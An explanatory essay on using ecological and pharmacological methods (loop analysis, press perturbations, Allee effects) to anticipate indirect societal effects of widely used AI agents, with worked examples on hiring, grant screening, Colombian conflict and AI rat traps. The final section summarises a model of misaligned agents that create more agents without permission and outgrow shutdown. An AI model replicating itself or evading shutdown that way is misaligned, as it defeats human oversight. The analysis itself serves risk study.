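# Anticipating the Indirect Societal Effects of Widely Deployed AI Agents: What Ecology and Pharmacology Can Offer

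## What higher-order effects are and why biologists' methods are proposed for them

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself on behalf of a person or organisation. Given an instruction such as "find ten suitable vacancies and apply", it searches the web, opens files, fills in forms and reports back, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. The difference is one of degree. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) draws no sharp line but lists four traits that make a system more agentic: it can reach a goal without being told how, it acts on the world with no person in between, it behaves as if it had a definite objective, and it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period.

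When large numbers of people use AI agents, other people and organisations respond, and still others respond to those responses. Ecologists have long traced similar chains of effects through food webs, and pharmacologists through living bodies. It is an open question whether their methods can help anticipate how agents will affect work, public information and institutions.

### The orders of effect

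A first-order effect is a change that the use of agents produces directly, such as software writing a job application instead of the applicant. A second-order effect is a change in what people or organisations do in response. Applicants send many more applications because each one takes almost no effort. Employers receive too many to read and change how they hire, perhaps by dropping the cover letter or by filling posts through personal referrals. A third-order effect is a change in a wider system, such as a profession or a public institution, that follows from second-order effects. If most employers in a profession turn to referrals, newcomers without contacts can no longer get in, and over some years the makeup of the profession changes. "Higher-order effects" means the second and third orders together.

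Someone who inspected each letter might find nothing wrong with it. The letters could be accurate, polite and better than what the applicants would have written.

Much of the vocabulary for such chains comes from ecology. An indirect effect is an effect of one thing on another that passes through a third. For example, a predator that eats grazing animals helps the plants those animals would have eaten. Similarly, agents can hurt a job-seeker who has never used one, because the employer has stopped reading cover letters. A cascade is a chain of indirect effects in which each change sets off the next.

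Ecologists also distinguish a press perturbation, which is sustained pressure on one part of a system, from a pulse perturbation, which is a single shock. If a job board had a surge of applications one weekend, employers would clear the backlog and carry on as before. Agents that write applications every day are a press perturbation, and employers have reason to adapt their hiring to it.

A feedback loop is a chain of effects that leads back to its own starting point. For example, employers with too many applications answer fewer of them, and applicants who hear nothing apply for still more jobs. Suppose agents add 100 applications a week to a market, and every 100 extra applications lead applicants to send 50 more. Those 50 lead to another 25, those 25 lead to 12 or 13, and the total increase settles at 200. In general, if each extra application leads to *g* more, an initial increase of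 *p* becomes *p*/(1 − *g*), provided *g* is between −1 and 1, whereas counting only the direct effect always gives *p*. A loop can also shrink the initial increase. If the crowding discourages applicants, so that *g* is −0.5, the same 100 becomes about 67. If *g* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it.

The last of these basic terms is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the change under study. If applications per vacancy double in a year when agents spread and unemployment also rises, agents did not necessarily cause the doubling. Their effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers estimate it from a comparison, such as with an occupation that agents reached later.

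A higher-order effect is a late link in a chain of effects. It differs from what ecologists call a "higher-order interaction", in which a third species changes how two others interact. For example, a thick bush where mice can hide reduces the number of mice each owl catches, though the bush neither feeds the owls nor eats the mice. A job board that capped applications per person would have a similar role in hiring, because it would change how strongly applicants' use of agents affects employers. A chain of effects can be long without including any interactions of this kind.

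### How widely people use agents in late 2026

In 2023 Chan and colleagues wrote that systems able to make open-ended decisions over long periods had "not yet seen widespread public deployment". That has changed, most clearly at work. OpenAI's main work agents are Codex, which it first built for programmers, and ChatGPT Work, for general office tasks. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users at the start of June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). By the end of September the company counted more than 35 million for the two products together, as reported in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网). The two counts are not directly comparable, because the second includes ChatGPT Work, which opened only in July. Growth has also been fast in China, where the developer DeepSeek's agent platform went from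 about 271,000 daily users at the end of September to 1.54 million in early November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek’s AI Agent Platform Hits 1.54 Million Daily Users* (2026).

webindia123's *OpenAI flags AI adoption gap in Europe despite 8-fold surge* (2026) reported in October that agents now account for more than half of the output on OpenAI's enterprise and business platforms in the European Union. This figure covers only one company's business customers. It also measures output, and an agent on a long task can produce far more text than a chatbot giving a short answer, so the share of people using agents, or of tasks done by them, may be much lower.

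People are also handing larger pieces of work to agents. In *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI staff and paid contractors studied Codex records. They found that the share of individual users who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of the year. They also found that more than 10% of users run three or more agents at once at some point each week.

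Consumers, on the other hand, have barely begun to let agents buy things for them. Uber handled about 320 million trips and orders in the week of Halloween 2026, and agents placed four of the rides and 500 of the food orders, according to TechSpot's *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb reveal how few people are actually using AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had seen several hundred agent orders in total. Consumer agents are available, and within weeks of its launch in September, more than 3 million people a week were giving instructions to Muse, the agent made by Facebook's owner Meta, according to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. But Uber's chief executive pointed out that a person can book a ride in about 50 seconds, so an agent can save them little time. Higher-order effects will probably appear first where an agent saves its user hours and someone else must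 then spend time on what it produces, as with job applications.

### Why tests of a model's outputs miss these effects

Developers judge AI systems mainly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with scored answers. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests cannot, on their own, show what happens once people use AI in context. Most benchmarks for generative AI pair one query with one response and score the response, typically for accuracy or policy violations. They don't measure whether the person reading the response believes it or what that person does next. Schwartz and colleagues consider this omission arguably the biggest weakness of benchmarking. They doubt that larger benchmarks would fix it, since the need for scale pushes evaluators towards static data and narrow tasks that leave out the context.

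They then match methods to questions. A benchmark can show how often a system gives the most accurate answer. Whether AI assistants improve the quality of work, or how productivity gains will transform different kinds of employment over time, are matters for programme evaluation, the study of what a scheme achieves in the place where it operates. (They also number the effects differently. For them a system's immediate outputs are first-order effects, the longer-term results of deployment are second-order, and broader changes from AI's role in society are third-order. The accuracy of a cover letter is thus a first-order matter on their count. On the numbering by responses, it is not yet an effect of any order.)

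Their remedy has two main parts, field testing and red teaming. In field testing, hundreds or thousands of people use an AI system over days or weeks in a partly controlled setting. Evaluators randomly assign people to conditions, watch how they adapt from session to session, and record both what the system produces and what people do afterward. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Schwartz and colleagues want members of the public to take part alongside experts, partly because ordinary people find "off-label" uses that experts may not foresee. The term comes from medicine, where it means prescribing a drug for a purpose the regulator has not approved.

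*Reality Check* is a position paper and reports no field test. Its negative claim holds up, since no score for a cover letter can predict what ten thousand employers will do next. Its positive proposal is more limited. Schwartz and colleagues concede that results from thousands of people do not automatically add up to knowledge about the workforce or democracy, and the hiring example suggests why. If an evaluator gave agents to a thousand applicants for six weeks, the trial would show whether they apply for more jobs, but not how employers react when every applicant has an agent, because a thousand people scattered over a national labour market hardly change what any one employer receives. Employers' reactions depend on how many applicants have agents, a pattern ecologists call density dependence, so a trial with few participants cannot reproduce them.

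A similar gap exists when agents interact. In a 2025 essay, SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, pointed out that each agent may act as its user wishes while the agents together produce something nobody intended. Most safety evaluations take place inside individual laboratories, and when the essay was published, no framework required or enabled those laboratories to test how their agents behave with one another's. The essay cites the flash crash of 2010 as a precedent, when escalating interactions between high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to a 15-minute fall in the US stock market that cost roughly $1 trillion. That cascade ran from machine to machine, and investigators could reconstruct it from trading records. A cascade through employers, applicants and professional bodies may take years and leave much less evidence.

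### What ecology and pharmacology have to offer

Field tests do not capture the later effects in a causal chain, so studying them requires another method. Two possible sources are ecology and systems pharmacology, which models how a drug acts on a whole network of molecules, cells and organs instead of on one target. Some researchers have already built ecological models of AI systems, and others propose to monitor AI much as regulators monitor medicines.

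The first reason to draw on ecology and pharmacology is that both study the same form of problem, a sustained intervention in a network that compensates. When a fishing fleet takes a predatory fish year after year, the fish's prey may multiply, whatever the prey eats may dwindle, and a rival predator may move in and partly undo the change. Similarly, a daily drug that relaxes the blood vessels lowers blood pressure, but the body responds with a faster heartbeat and by retaining salt and water, which push the pressure back up. A doctor who knew only the drug's effect on blood vessels would expect too large a fall in pressure. An analyst who knows only that AI agents write job applications quickly could similarly misjudge their effect on hiring.

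Researchers in both fields have also spent decades checking their predictions. Ecologists add or remove species in plots and ponds and compare the results with what their models predicted. Drug developers test their expectations in clinical trials, and regulators continue to monitor drugs after they go on sale. The failed predictions are as valuable here as the successful ones, because they help outsiders judge how often a method got even the direction of an effect right. Nobody can yet judge this for methods applied to AI agents, because the agents have not been in wide use for long enough.

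The methods don't require employers to resemble animals, but they carry over only if two conditions hold, and neither obviously does. First, researchers must be able to work out who affects whom. Ecologists can sometimes do this by examining stomach contents, a method unavailable to researchers studying the labour market. Second, the links must stay roughly the same while the disturbance continues. This condition may fail because people can change the rules by which they respond, sometimes after reading a forecast of their own behaviour.

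### Detecting effects and predicting them

Chan and colleagues urged researchers to anticipate the harms of agentic systems, especially systemic and delayed ones, rather than only react to them. However, "anticipate" can refer to two different tasks.

One task is to detect an effect that is under way. If employers are already dropping cover letters, job advertisements and hiring records contain the evidence, and researchers have to notice the pattern early and rule out other causes. The hard part is estimating what would have happened without AI agents. A detection method can fail by raising false alarms or by missing real changes.

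The other task is to predict an effect that has not begun. Because no records of it exist, the forecaster has to reason from a picture of who affects whom, and commit to an answer before any employer has changed anything. The forecaster can get the effect's direction, size or date wrong, or miss the effect entirely because nobody thought of the connection that produces it.

Skill at predicting indirect effects is poor evidence of skill at detecting them, and vice versa. A regulator may detect a drug's side effect from patients' reports though no pharmacologist predicted it, and a pharmacologist may predict one that is too slow or too rare to stand out in the reports. Prediction rests on weaker evidence than detection but leaves more time to act. By the time a shift to referrals shows up in hiring records, for example, firms may have dismantled the recruitment process they would need to go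 back to.

A single chain of effects can require both detection, to find out whether applications are piling up, and prediction, to estimate the make-up of a profession in five years. A forecaster who knows that the first effect in the chain has appeared can better judge the next. To credit a method with anticipating an effect, we therefore need to know both when the method flagged the effect and when the effect began.

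## Theory from ecology: working out indirect effects from a network of influences

Ecologists use loop analysis, which the biologist Richard Levins introduced in 1974, to predict indirect effects. The analyst draws a diagram of which parts of a system raise or lower which others, then works out which way each part will have moved once the system has adjusted to sustained pressure on one of them. The method is not specific to animals. *On the History of Ecosystem Dynamical Modeling* (Cosme, Thomas and Gaucherel, 2023) traces it back to the economics of the 1920s.

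### Drawing the network

The analyst first lists the parts, which are anything whose level can rise or fall, such as the number of hares in a forest or the hours an office spends on screening. For each pair, the analyst then asks whether more of one would directly speed up or slow down the growth of the other if everything else stayed the same. An arrow marks a positive effect, and a line ending in a filled circle marks a negative one. Most parts also have a negative link to themselves, because a crowded population grows more slowly. The finished diagram is a signed network with no numbers.

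Suppose a fund awards small grants based on written submissions, and people begin to use agents to write them. Let M be the number of machine-written submissions, R the effort the fund puts into screening, and H the success of honest applicants, who write their own. More machine-written submissions lead the fund to screen harder, which discourages people from sending them. Machine-written submissions also reduce honest applicants' success, while screening increases it by filtering those submissions out.

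Suppose agents get cheaper, which puts steady upward pressure on M. M affects H by two routes. The direct route is negative, because of the crowding. The other runs through screening and is positive, since M raises R and R raises H. (The sign of a route is the product of the signs along it.) Because the routes have opposite signs, we can't tell from the signs alone whether honest applicants end up better or worse off. Loop analysts call such a prediction conditional, because it depends on which route is stronger.

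Other predictions from the same diagram hold however strong or weak the links are. If a donor pays for more screening, R raises H directly and also raises it indirectly by reducing M, since M lowers H. Both effects are positive, so honest applicants gain.

Giordano and Altafini (2017), in *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks*, describe a class of networks in which the signs of the links are enough to predict the direction of every effect. Every loop that runs through more than one part of such a network has an even number of negative links. A predator and its prey break this rule because the prey feeds the predator and the predator reduces the prey. Submissions and screening break it in the same way. Institutions tend to resist whatever burdens them, so networks of social effects will rarely belong to this class.

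### Putting numbers on the links

To resolve a conditional prediction, the analyst needs the strengths of the links. In the invented example, let M, R and H now stand for changes from the old resting state, the levels at which everything had settled before agents got cheaper. Let *p* be the steady push on M, and let M′ be the rate at which M is changing, and likewise for the others:

M′ = *p* − M − 0.5R

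R′ = 0.8M − R

H′ = −0.5M + *c*R − H

The number *c* is how strongly screening helps honest applicants, and nobody at the fund has measured it. The coefficients, excluding the push, make up the community matrix, A. Each entry is the direct effect of the part in its column on the growth of the part in its row.

| | M | R | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Growth of M** | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| **Growth of R** | 0.8 | −1 | 0 |
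| **Growth of H** | −0.5 | *c* | −1 |

(Ecologists have used the name "community matrix" for several different tables, a confusion that *Characterizing species interactions to understand press perturbations* (2016) sets out to clear up. The one here is the Jacobian matrix, evaluated at the resting state.)

At the new resting state, all three rates are zero. The second equation then gives R = 0.8M. Substituting that into the first gives M = *p*/1.4, and the third gives H = (0.8*c* − 0.5)M. If *c* is 0.9, the success of honest applicants rises by 0.157*p*. If *c* is 0.4, it falls by 0.129*p*. The sign changes at *c* = 0.625, so whether the cheap agents help or harm the people who don't use them depends on the strength of a single poorly known link.

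Substitution by hand is impractical with ten or twenty parts, but matrix algebra gives the same answer in one step. At rest, A times the changes plus the push equals zero, so the changes equal −A⁻¹ (the negative inverse of A) times the push. Each column of −A⁻¹ lists the eventual change in every part per unit of sustained push on one part.

| Final change in | Push on M | Push on R | Push on H |
|---|---|---|---|
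| **M** | 0.714 | −0.357 | 0 |
| **R** | 0.571 | 0.714 | 0 |
| **H, if *c* = 0.9** | 0.157 | 0.821 | 1 |
| **H, if *c* = 0.4** | −0.129 | 0.464 | 1 |

The 1.4 comes from the feedback loop. An extra submission raises screening by 0.8, which lowers submissions by 0.4, so in the formula *p*/(1 − *g*) for a push that feeds back on itself, *g* is −0.4 and the denominator is 1.4. Inverting the matrix accounts for all the loops in a network at once. Iles and Novak (2016), in *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically Constrained Food Webs*, write the inverse as an infinite sum over chains of every length, starting with single direct links. Each chain contributes the product of its link strengths, so a long chain of weak links adds very little.

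### Short experiments and long ones

The table gives only the final state, and an experimenter who looks earlier may find something quite different. The ecologists Edward Bender, Ted Case and Michael Gilpin explained why in a 1984 paper on perturbation experiments. In a pulse experiment, the ecologist changes one population once and measures how fast the others begin to change. Only direct effects have had time to act, so the result estimates entries of A. In a press experiment, the ecologist maintains the change until every population has settled, so the result combines direct effects with all the indirect ones, as −A⁻¹ does.

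The invented fund shows how misleading the difference can be. Suppose *c* = 0.9, so that honest applicants gain in the end, and time is measured in months. Their success falls at first, because submissions pile up before screening has grown to meet them. It reaches a low of about 0.08*p* below the old level after some six weeks, returns to that level after a little over two and a half months, and then rises towards its final gain of 0.157*p*. A careful evaluator who stopped after two months would correctly report that agents were harming honest applicants, but would miss their eventual gain.

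In principle, an ecologist can recover the whole community matrix from press experiments by disturbing each part in turn and measuring every response. A system of *n* parts requires *n* long experiments with *n* measurements each. Dambacher, Li and Rossignol (2003), in *Qualitative predictions in model ecosystems*, looked for published cases in natural systems and found two, an abandoned field and a university lawn. Nobody could do the same in a labour market by holding employers' screening effort artificially high for a few years, then application numbers, then referrals.

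### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the system has a resting state and returns to it after a small disturbance. The invented fund meets this assumption, but a profession whose hiring was already changing for other reasons may have no resting state from which to measure a departure. Even in a system that does return, a small disturbance can grow before it dies away. *Reactivity of complex communities can be more important than stability* (2023) found this in many randomly generated ecological networks. It also found that this early growth can predict extinctions better than eventual stability does, particularly when disturbances are frequent.

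The push must also be small. In the matrix, doubling the push doubles the effect, but real responses are nonlinear. Iles and Novak concede that no one yet knows how small the push must be. The spread of AI agents may well be too large a push for this method.

Finally, loop analysis assumes that the links stay the same. Cosme and colleagues point out that it cannot handle a link whose sign changes with the level of its cause. For example, a little screening might help honest applicants, but very heavy screening would reject many of them by mistake, so *c* would go from positive to negative as screening increased. And if the fund stopped taking open submissions and instead invited people it already knew, most of the diagram would no longer apply.

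### Why large networks defeat the method

The example has one doubtful link, but a real network has dozens. In *The indeterminacy of ecological interactions as perceived through perturbation experiments* (1988), the ecologist Peter Yodzis assigned random but plausible strengths to the links in published food webs and computed the long-run effects. When he knew the strengths only to within an order of magnitude, the direction of many effects changed from one random draw to the next. An ecologist could know exactly which species eat which and still be unable to tell whether removing a predator would increase or decrease the population of a given fish.

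Indirect effects can outweigh direct ones even in well-measured food webs. In *Press perturbations and indirect effects in real food webs*, Montoya, Woodward and colleagues (2009) studied nine unusually well-measured webs, from an estuary, a stream and seven soils. They inverted the matrices of estimated link strengths and found that in 40% of predator–prey links the predator's net effect on the prey was positive. This can happen when the predator also eats the prey's competitor. In seven of the nine webs, indirect effects mattered more where the predator's direct effect was weak. The 40% figure is a calculation, and nobody removed the predators to check it. Still, it is a reason not to infer the net effect from the direct link alone, as people do in most informal forecasts about AI.

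In *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge*, Novak, Wootton and colleagues (2011) report that useful prediction requires very accurate estimates of link strengths once a network has more than about 25 pairwise interactions. Even a ten-part diagram of hiring would reach that size if just over half of its pairs were connected.

*Calculating the weighted-predictions matrix of loop analysis* (Novak 2011), a supplement to the same study, gives results for 17 real food webs of 25 to 155 species or groups. Predictions from signs alone matched the direction computed from a full set of hypothetical link strengths 60% of the time in the best web, a New Zealand stream, and 50% of the time, no better than chance, in ten others. These results show how much information signs carry under ideal conditions, with the diagram complete and every assumption satisfied.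 Rough estimates of the strengths improved on signs alone, on average, so forecasters should label links "strong" or "weak" when they can.

### Ways to recover some predictability

Some predictions are much safer than others, which an average over all of them doesn't show. Dambacher and colleagues score each prediction by how far its routes agree in sign. They count the positive and negative feedback cycles that contribute to a response, then divide the difference between the two counts by the total. The score is 1 if all the cycles have the same sign and 0 if they split evenly. In the invented example, the effect of extra screening on honest applicants scores 1 and the effect of extra machine-written submissions scores 0. In a published five-part model of plankton, 8 of the 25 predictions score 1, 5 score 0, and the other 12 fall in between.

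To test how reliable predictions with intermediate scores are, they assigned random link strengths, spanning two orders of magnitude, to 18 networks of five or ten parts. They concluded that a score of 0.5, which means that three out of four cycles push in the same direction, is a reasonable threshold for trusting the predicted sign. An analyst can then use the predictions that meet this threshold and discard the rest.

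Modellers now usually run simulations instead of counting. They keep the diagram fixed, draw random strengths for all the links, discard any draw that makes the system unstable, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. If H falls in 900 of a thousand runs, they report 90% agreement on a fall.

That figure depends partly on the modeller's settings, so it shouldn't be read as a 90% chance. The invented fund shows why. Suppose an analyst knows only the signs of the links and draws their strengths evenly between 0 and 1, but leaves each part's self-limitation fixed at 1. Honest applicants then lose out in 75% of draws, because the harmful route has one link and the helpful route has two, and the product of two fractions tends to be smaller than a single one. If the analyst also draws the self-limitation of screening at random, the share drops to exactly 50%, even though the fund hasn't changed.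 A forecast that quotes such a percentage should include the settings used to produce it.

Giordano and Altafini offer a stricter test that avoids this problem. The analyst gives a range for each link instead of a distribution, then checks whether a net effect keeps its sign throughout those ranges. Only the extremes need checking, where each link is at the top or bottom of its range. If the fund knows only that *c* lies between 0.4 and 0.9, the effect on honest applicants has no definite sign. If a modest study narrows the range to between 0.7 and 0.9, honest applicants gain at both ends, by 0.043*p* to 0.157*p*. The fund can therefore use the test to see which measurement would be worth paying for.

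In *How to predict community responses to perturbations*, Aufderheide, Rudolf and colleagues (2013) used model food webs to show that ecologists need not measure every link equally well, and they developed a procedure for deciding which to measure next. Iles and Novak argue that complexity can make prediction easier. In their simulated food webs, body size sets the strength of each link, as it roughly does in nature, which produces a few strong links and many weak ones. Indirect effects fade quickly as they pass through the weak links, so direct effects dominate. For a given number of species, webs with more connections were easier to predict, and knowing just the strongest 5% of links accurately improved predictions a good deal. Earlier work that ignored body size had found little benefit from measuring even the strongest half.

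Predictions for large webs with few connections were still only slightly better than a coin flip. The better results for other webs depend on the rule about body size. Nobody has found a comparable rule for how strongly employers respond to applicants, so it would be rash to assume that the strengths of influences in social networks follow the same pattern and make prediction easier.

Another option is to leave the weak links out of the diagram. Tam, Lucey and colleagues (2025), in *Is there a "sweet spot" of model complexity for qualitative models*, tested this for the western Scotian Shelf and the Bay of Fundy in Canada. They derived six signed networks from a detailed numerical model of 28 elements. One kept all the links, and the others dropped those weaker than 10%, 20% and so on up to 50%. They ran each network 1,000 times with simulated changes in phytoplankton, small open-water fish,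 seals and fishing, and reported a direction of change only when more than 600 runs agreed on it.

Tam and colleagues had expected a network of middling complexity to match the numerical model best, but no single network did so in every case. The full network mostly gave mixed answers. The sparsest networks came closest for pushes on small fish or on fishing, while networks that kept links above 10% to 30% came closest for phytoplankton. Some of the agreement meant little, because the push hardly travelled in the sparsest networks. Most elements did not respond, which counted as a match wherever the numerical model also showed no change. Because the standard of comparison was itself a model, the study shows how much an analyst loses by simplifying, but leaves open whether either version describes the sea. They advise building several networks and trusting what they have in common.

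Spatial structure may also make the effects of a disturbance easier to predict. Mougi (2017), in *Spatial complexity enhances predictability in food webs*, simulated food webs of 20 species in up to a dozen habitats, with animals moving between them. Predictions for any one habitat were most reliable when movement was moderate, because part of the disturbance then spreads to other habitats before it can feed back through the local web, and indirect effects obscure the direct effect less. Without movement, the whole disturbance stays in the local web, and with a lot of movement, the habitats behave as one large web and the disturbance returns.

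Mougi disturbed only one place, and leaves open what happens when the pressure is felt everywhere, as with global warming. The release of AI agents is much closer to that second case, because companies mostly release them to whole countries at once. His result would be encouraging for a forecaster if agents arrived in one town or one profession at a time and people were free to move elsewhere.

### A signed network of conflict in Colombia

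Loop analysis has already been applied to social variables. In *The web of conflict-related interactions in Colombia*, Bodini, Vivian and colleagues (2024) used it to study how rural policies would play out after the 2016 peace agreement between the government and the FARC guerrillas. They chose nine variables: forest cover, ecosystem function, small farms, large landholdings, available land, capital-intensive business such as palm oil, illicit business such as coca, displaced people, and violence. Participants in a 2018 workshop in Colombia told them which variables raise or lower which others, and the researchers checked the answers against the literature. Asking participants is one way to identify links in a social system such as a labour market, where there is no equivalent of examining an animal's stomach contents. People inside a system can often say whether one variable raises or lowers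 another, even when they don't know how strong the effect is.

They did not always agree, so the team built 36 versions of the network. The team had yearly figures from 2002 to 2020 for six of the variables, such as hectares of coca, which gave 15 pairs to compare. It simulated random disturbances to all the variables 1,000 times for each network and counted the runs in which the simulated changes matched the signs of all 15 observed correlations. The best network matched all 15 in 580 runs and the worst in 12.

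Bodini and colleagues consider 580 satisfactory because matching 15 pairs at once is so unlikely, but a chance match is more likely than it sounds because the 15 signs are not independent. Forest, ecosystem function and small farming moved together, and large holdings, palm oil and coca moved together in the opposite direction. A run that puts each variable in the right group therefore gets all 15 signs right. There are only 32 ways to split six variables into two groups (counting the case where all move together), so blind guessing would succeed in about 31 runs out of 1,000. The best network still does far better than that, though several of the worst are close to it.

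The team uses the best network to predict that subsidised credit for palm oil would reduce forest and small farming and increase displacement and violence. Support for small farms would have the opposite effects and also shrink the coca business. When small farms are secure, fewer people are displaced, so the coca business loses its supply of labour and less forest is cleared for coca. A simpler analysis could easily miss this chain of effects.

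These predictions are plausible, and the team cites other research that agrees with several of them, but they do not yet show that the method can forecast reliably. The team chose the network because it fitted the years up to 2020. The team also had no data on violence, displacement or available land, which are central to its explanation, and it left out government, cities and roads.

The networks also differ on how peace would affect the forest. In the best one, less violence means more forest. In nine others, where armed groups also attack large landowners and agribusiness, less violence frees those businesses to clear more land. The team prefers the first answer because the nine fitted the correlations badly. But it also reports that the rate of deforestation rose by 44% after the peace agreement. The nine networks may have had this link right, or other armed groups may have moved into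 the territory the guerrillas left, so that violence never really fell. The data can't show which explanation is correct without figures for violence.

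## Ecological models built for AI systems

Loop analysis treats AI agents as a pressure on a network, as it would a drought or a new tax. In 2026 several research groups went further and published ecological models that include an AI system as one of the components.

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) makes the most general proposal, which is to assess the risk from uses of AI with indicators derived from theoretical ecology. It derives three such indicators from models of populations and ecosystems as illustrations. An indicator is a quantity that an analyst computes from a model and reads as a warning, which is less demanding than a full forecast. In an example not taken from the paper, *g*, the number of further applications that each extra job application sets off, could serve as an indicator for the job market. If *g* were rising towards 1, an analyst would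 have reason to worry even without knowing what employers were about to do.

The same case shows how hard an indicator can be to use. The loop multiplies an initial increase by ten when *g* is 0.9 and by twenty when it is 0.95, but researchers could hardly distinguish the two values by surveying applicants. Any faults in the model also carry over to the indicator. Researchers can learn whether high values tend to come before harm only by checking a series of past cases.

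### How a more accurate trap can wipe out the bird it should spare

The ecologist Will Godsoe and the mathematician Claire Postlethwaite modelled a trap that uses AI to recognise and kill rats while releasing weka, a flightless New Zealand bird. Rats threaten some weka populations. Godsoe, Postlethwaite and Breurkes (2025) explain the model for general readers, and the full study is *When does management using artificial intelligence lead to unintended consequences?* (2026). The trap can mistake a rat for a weka and release it, or mistake a weka for a rat and kill it. After each catch, the trap is out of use until it resets.

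Godsoe and colleagues start with a trap that releases 70% of the rats that enter and wrongly kills 1% of the weka. Compared with no trapping, the forest ends up with many fewer rats and slightly more weka. They then make the trap better at recognizing rats without changing the 1% error rate for weka. At first rats decline further and weka increase, but past a certain point both species die out.

A much simpler model with invented numbers shows why the change is so sudden. Let *x* be the number of rats as a share of what the forest holds without traps, and *r* the share of visiting rats that the trap recognises. The more rats a trap catches, the less time it spends open. Suppose the share of time it is open is

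F = 1/(1 + 20*rx*)

Rats breed faster when there are fewer of them, and a rat's risk of dying in a trap is proportional to *r*F. Their numbers settle where breeding balances trapping, which in suitable units is where

1 − *x* = 5.8*r*F

Suppose also that a sparse weka population grows by 20% a year if nothing kills the birds. Rats at full numbers would take 15% of the weka a year, and traps that were always open would kill 22%, given the 1% error. The table shows the levels at which both populations settle if trapping starts in a forest full of rats. Weka numbers are shown as a share of the population the forest would hold without rats or traps.

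| Rats recognised | Rats | Time traps are open | Weka |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No traps** | 100% | – | 25% |
| **30%** | 64% | 21% | 29% |
| **50%** | 56% | 15% | 41% |
| **60%** | 52% | 14% | 46% |
| **70%** | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Improving recognition up to 60% helps the weka because fewer rats attack them and more of the traps are already full. But full traps also protect the rats, since they can't catch another one. At about 65% recognition, the traps kill rats faster than the rats can breed. As the rats decline, more traps stay open, so each remaining rat is more likely to be caught and the decline speeds up. Once the rats are gone, every trap is open, and the weka lose 22% of their population to traps each year but can replace only 20%.

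The harm from a constant error rate depends on how many rats there are, which is a form of density dependence. In the simple model, the weka survive the loss of the rats only if the trap misidentifies fewer than about 0.9% of weka. The full study also concludes that weka can avoid extinction only if such mistakes are extremely rare.

This problem would not have been apparent from an accuracy score. On a test with equal numbers of rats and weka, going from 30% to 70% recognition of rats raises the trap's accuracy from 64.5% to 84.5%. The score doesn't measure how long a trap takes to reset or how fast weka breed, and the outcome depends on both. Even when ecologists only count animals, a single missed or false detection by an image classifier can substantially distort conclusions about a whole population, depending on where and when it happens, according to *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted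 Biodiversity Surveys* (2026). The paper proposes having people review the images that would tell them most about the ecological question.

A similar reversal could happen wherever people use AI to screen what other people send. Suppose a grant fund uses software to flag submissions that appear machine-written, and staff investigate as many of these as they have time for. While machine-written submissions are common, staff don't have time to reach most of the honest applicants flagged by mistake. If better detection discourages machine-written submissions, staff can investigate those applicants too, and may reject more of them even though the software makes no more mistakes than before.

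#### How closely real traps match the model

The published result is a calculation, and whether it applies in a forest depends on the traps. It assumes that a trap stops working once it has caught an animal. This is true of ordinary traps, which are useless until someone empties them, according to Professional Pest Manager's *AI is in the Picture for New Zealand Pest Control*. But the Multi-trap, which conservation groups in New Zealand are now testing, resets itself. Predator Free NZ's *Can AI help catch the last stoat?* reports that one such trap can kill several rats and possums within hours. A trap that is nearly always open exposes weka to the same risk whether rats are common or rare. If its error rate were too high, weka would start dying in the first weeks, when managers could still respond, rather than after years of apparent success.

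The Multi-trap also has to identify a target three times before it fires, usually with about 95% confidence. If each check had a 5% chance of mistaking a weka for a rat and the checks were independent, one weka in 8,000 would be misidentified all three times. The checks are unlikely to be independent, because a bird that looks like a rat in one image probably looks like one in the next. On Waiheke Island the traps spent several months recording animals without firing, and the stoat operations manager told Predator Free NZ that they never identified a weka as a target. This is encouraging, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many times weka visited the traps. Even a trap with a 1% error rate would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 300 visits.

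In March 2026, New Zealand's Department of Conservation announced a trial with 35 AI traps around huts on the Heaphy Track and 40 near two populations of rare snails (DOC, 2026). To test the model's main prediction, rangers would need to record weka numbers as well as rat catches, and keep recording both after rats had become scarce.

The rats may also be harder to eliminate than the model implies. *Rattus population genomics across the Haida Gwaii archipelago provides a framework* cites evidence that black rats, the same species as New Zealand's ship rats, recover quickly after severe reductions. Weka would then repeatedly face open traps between rat recoveries. The harm would be slower than in the model and harder to trace to the traps.

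### Thresholds in the number of agents

The simple trap model contains a threshold that the table doesn't show. At 60% recognition, a rat population that starts above 40% of its untrapped size settles at 52%, but one that starts below 40% dies out. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. *Estimating Allee Dynamics before They Can Be Observed* explains that a population with an Allee effect grows faster per head as it gets larger, at least while it is small. If the effect is strong, the population shrinks whenever it is below a critical size. The effect is named after the ecologist Warder Allee, who reported with Edith Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

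Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply the idea to AI. Their subject is misaligned agents, meaning agents that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and in particular agents that might set up more agents without permission. They ask when such a population would grow. In each period, a group of *N* agents makes a joint attempt to add members, which succeeds with probability *p*(*N*). Success adds κ new agents for each one already present. Over the same period, the group loses a fraction μ of its members, for example because someone shuts them down. The expected gain is κ*Np*(*N*) and the expected loss is μ*N*, so the population grows if

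*p*(*N*) > μ/κ

If success adds one agent for every two present and the group loses 10% of its members per period, the group needs a success rate above 20% to grow. When agents work separately, each agent's chance of success does not depend on the size of the group. Gains and losses are then both proportional to group size, so there is no critical size. But if agents do better by working together, the success rate *p*(*N*) rises with group size *N*, and a group that is too small to grow may be able to grow once it is larger, even if no individual agent improves.

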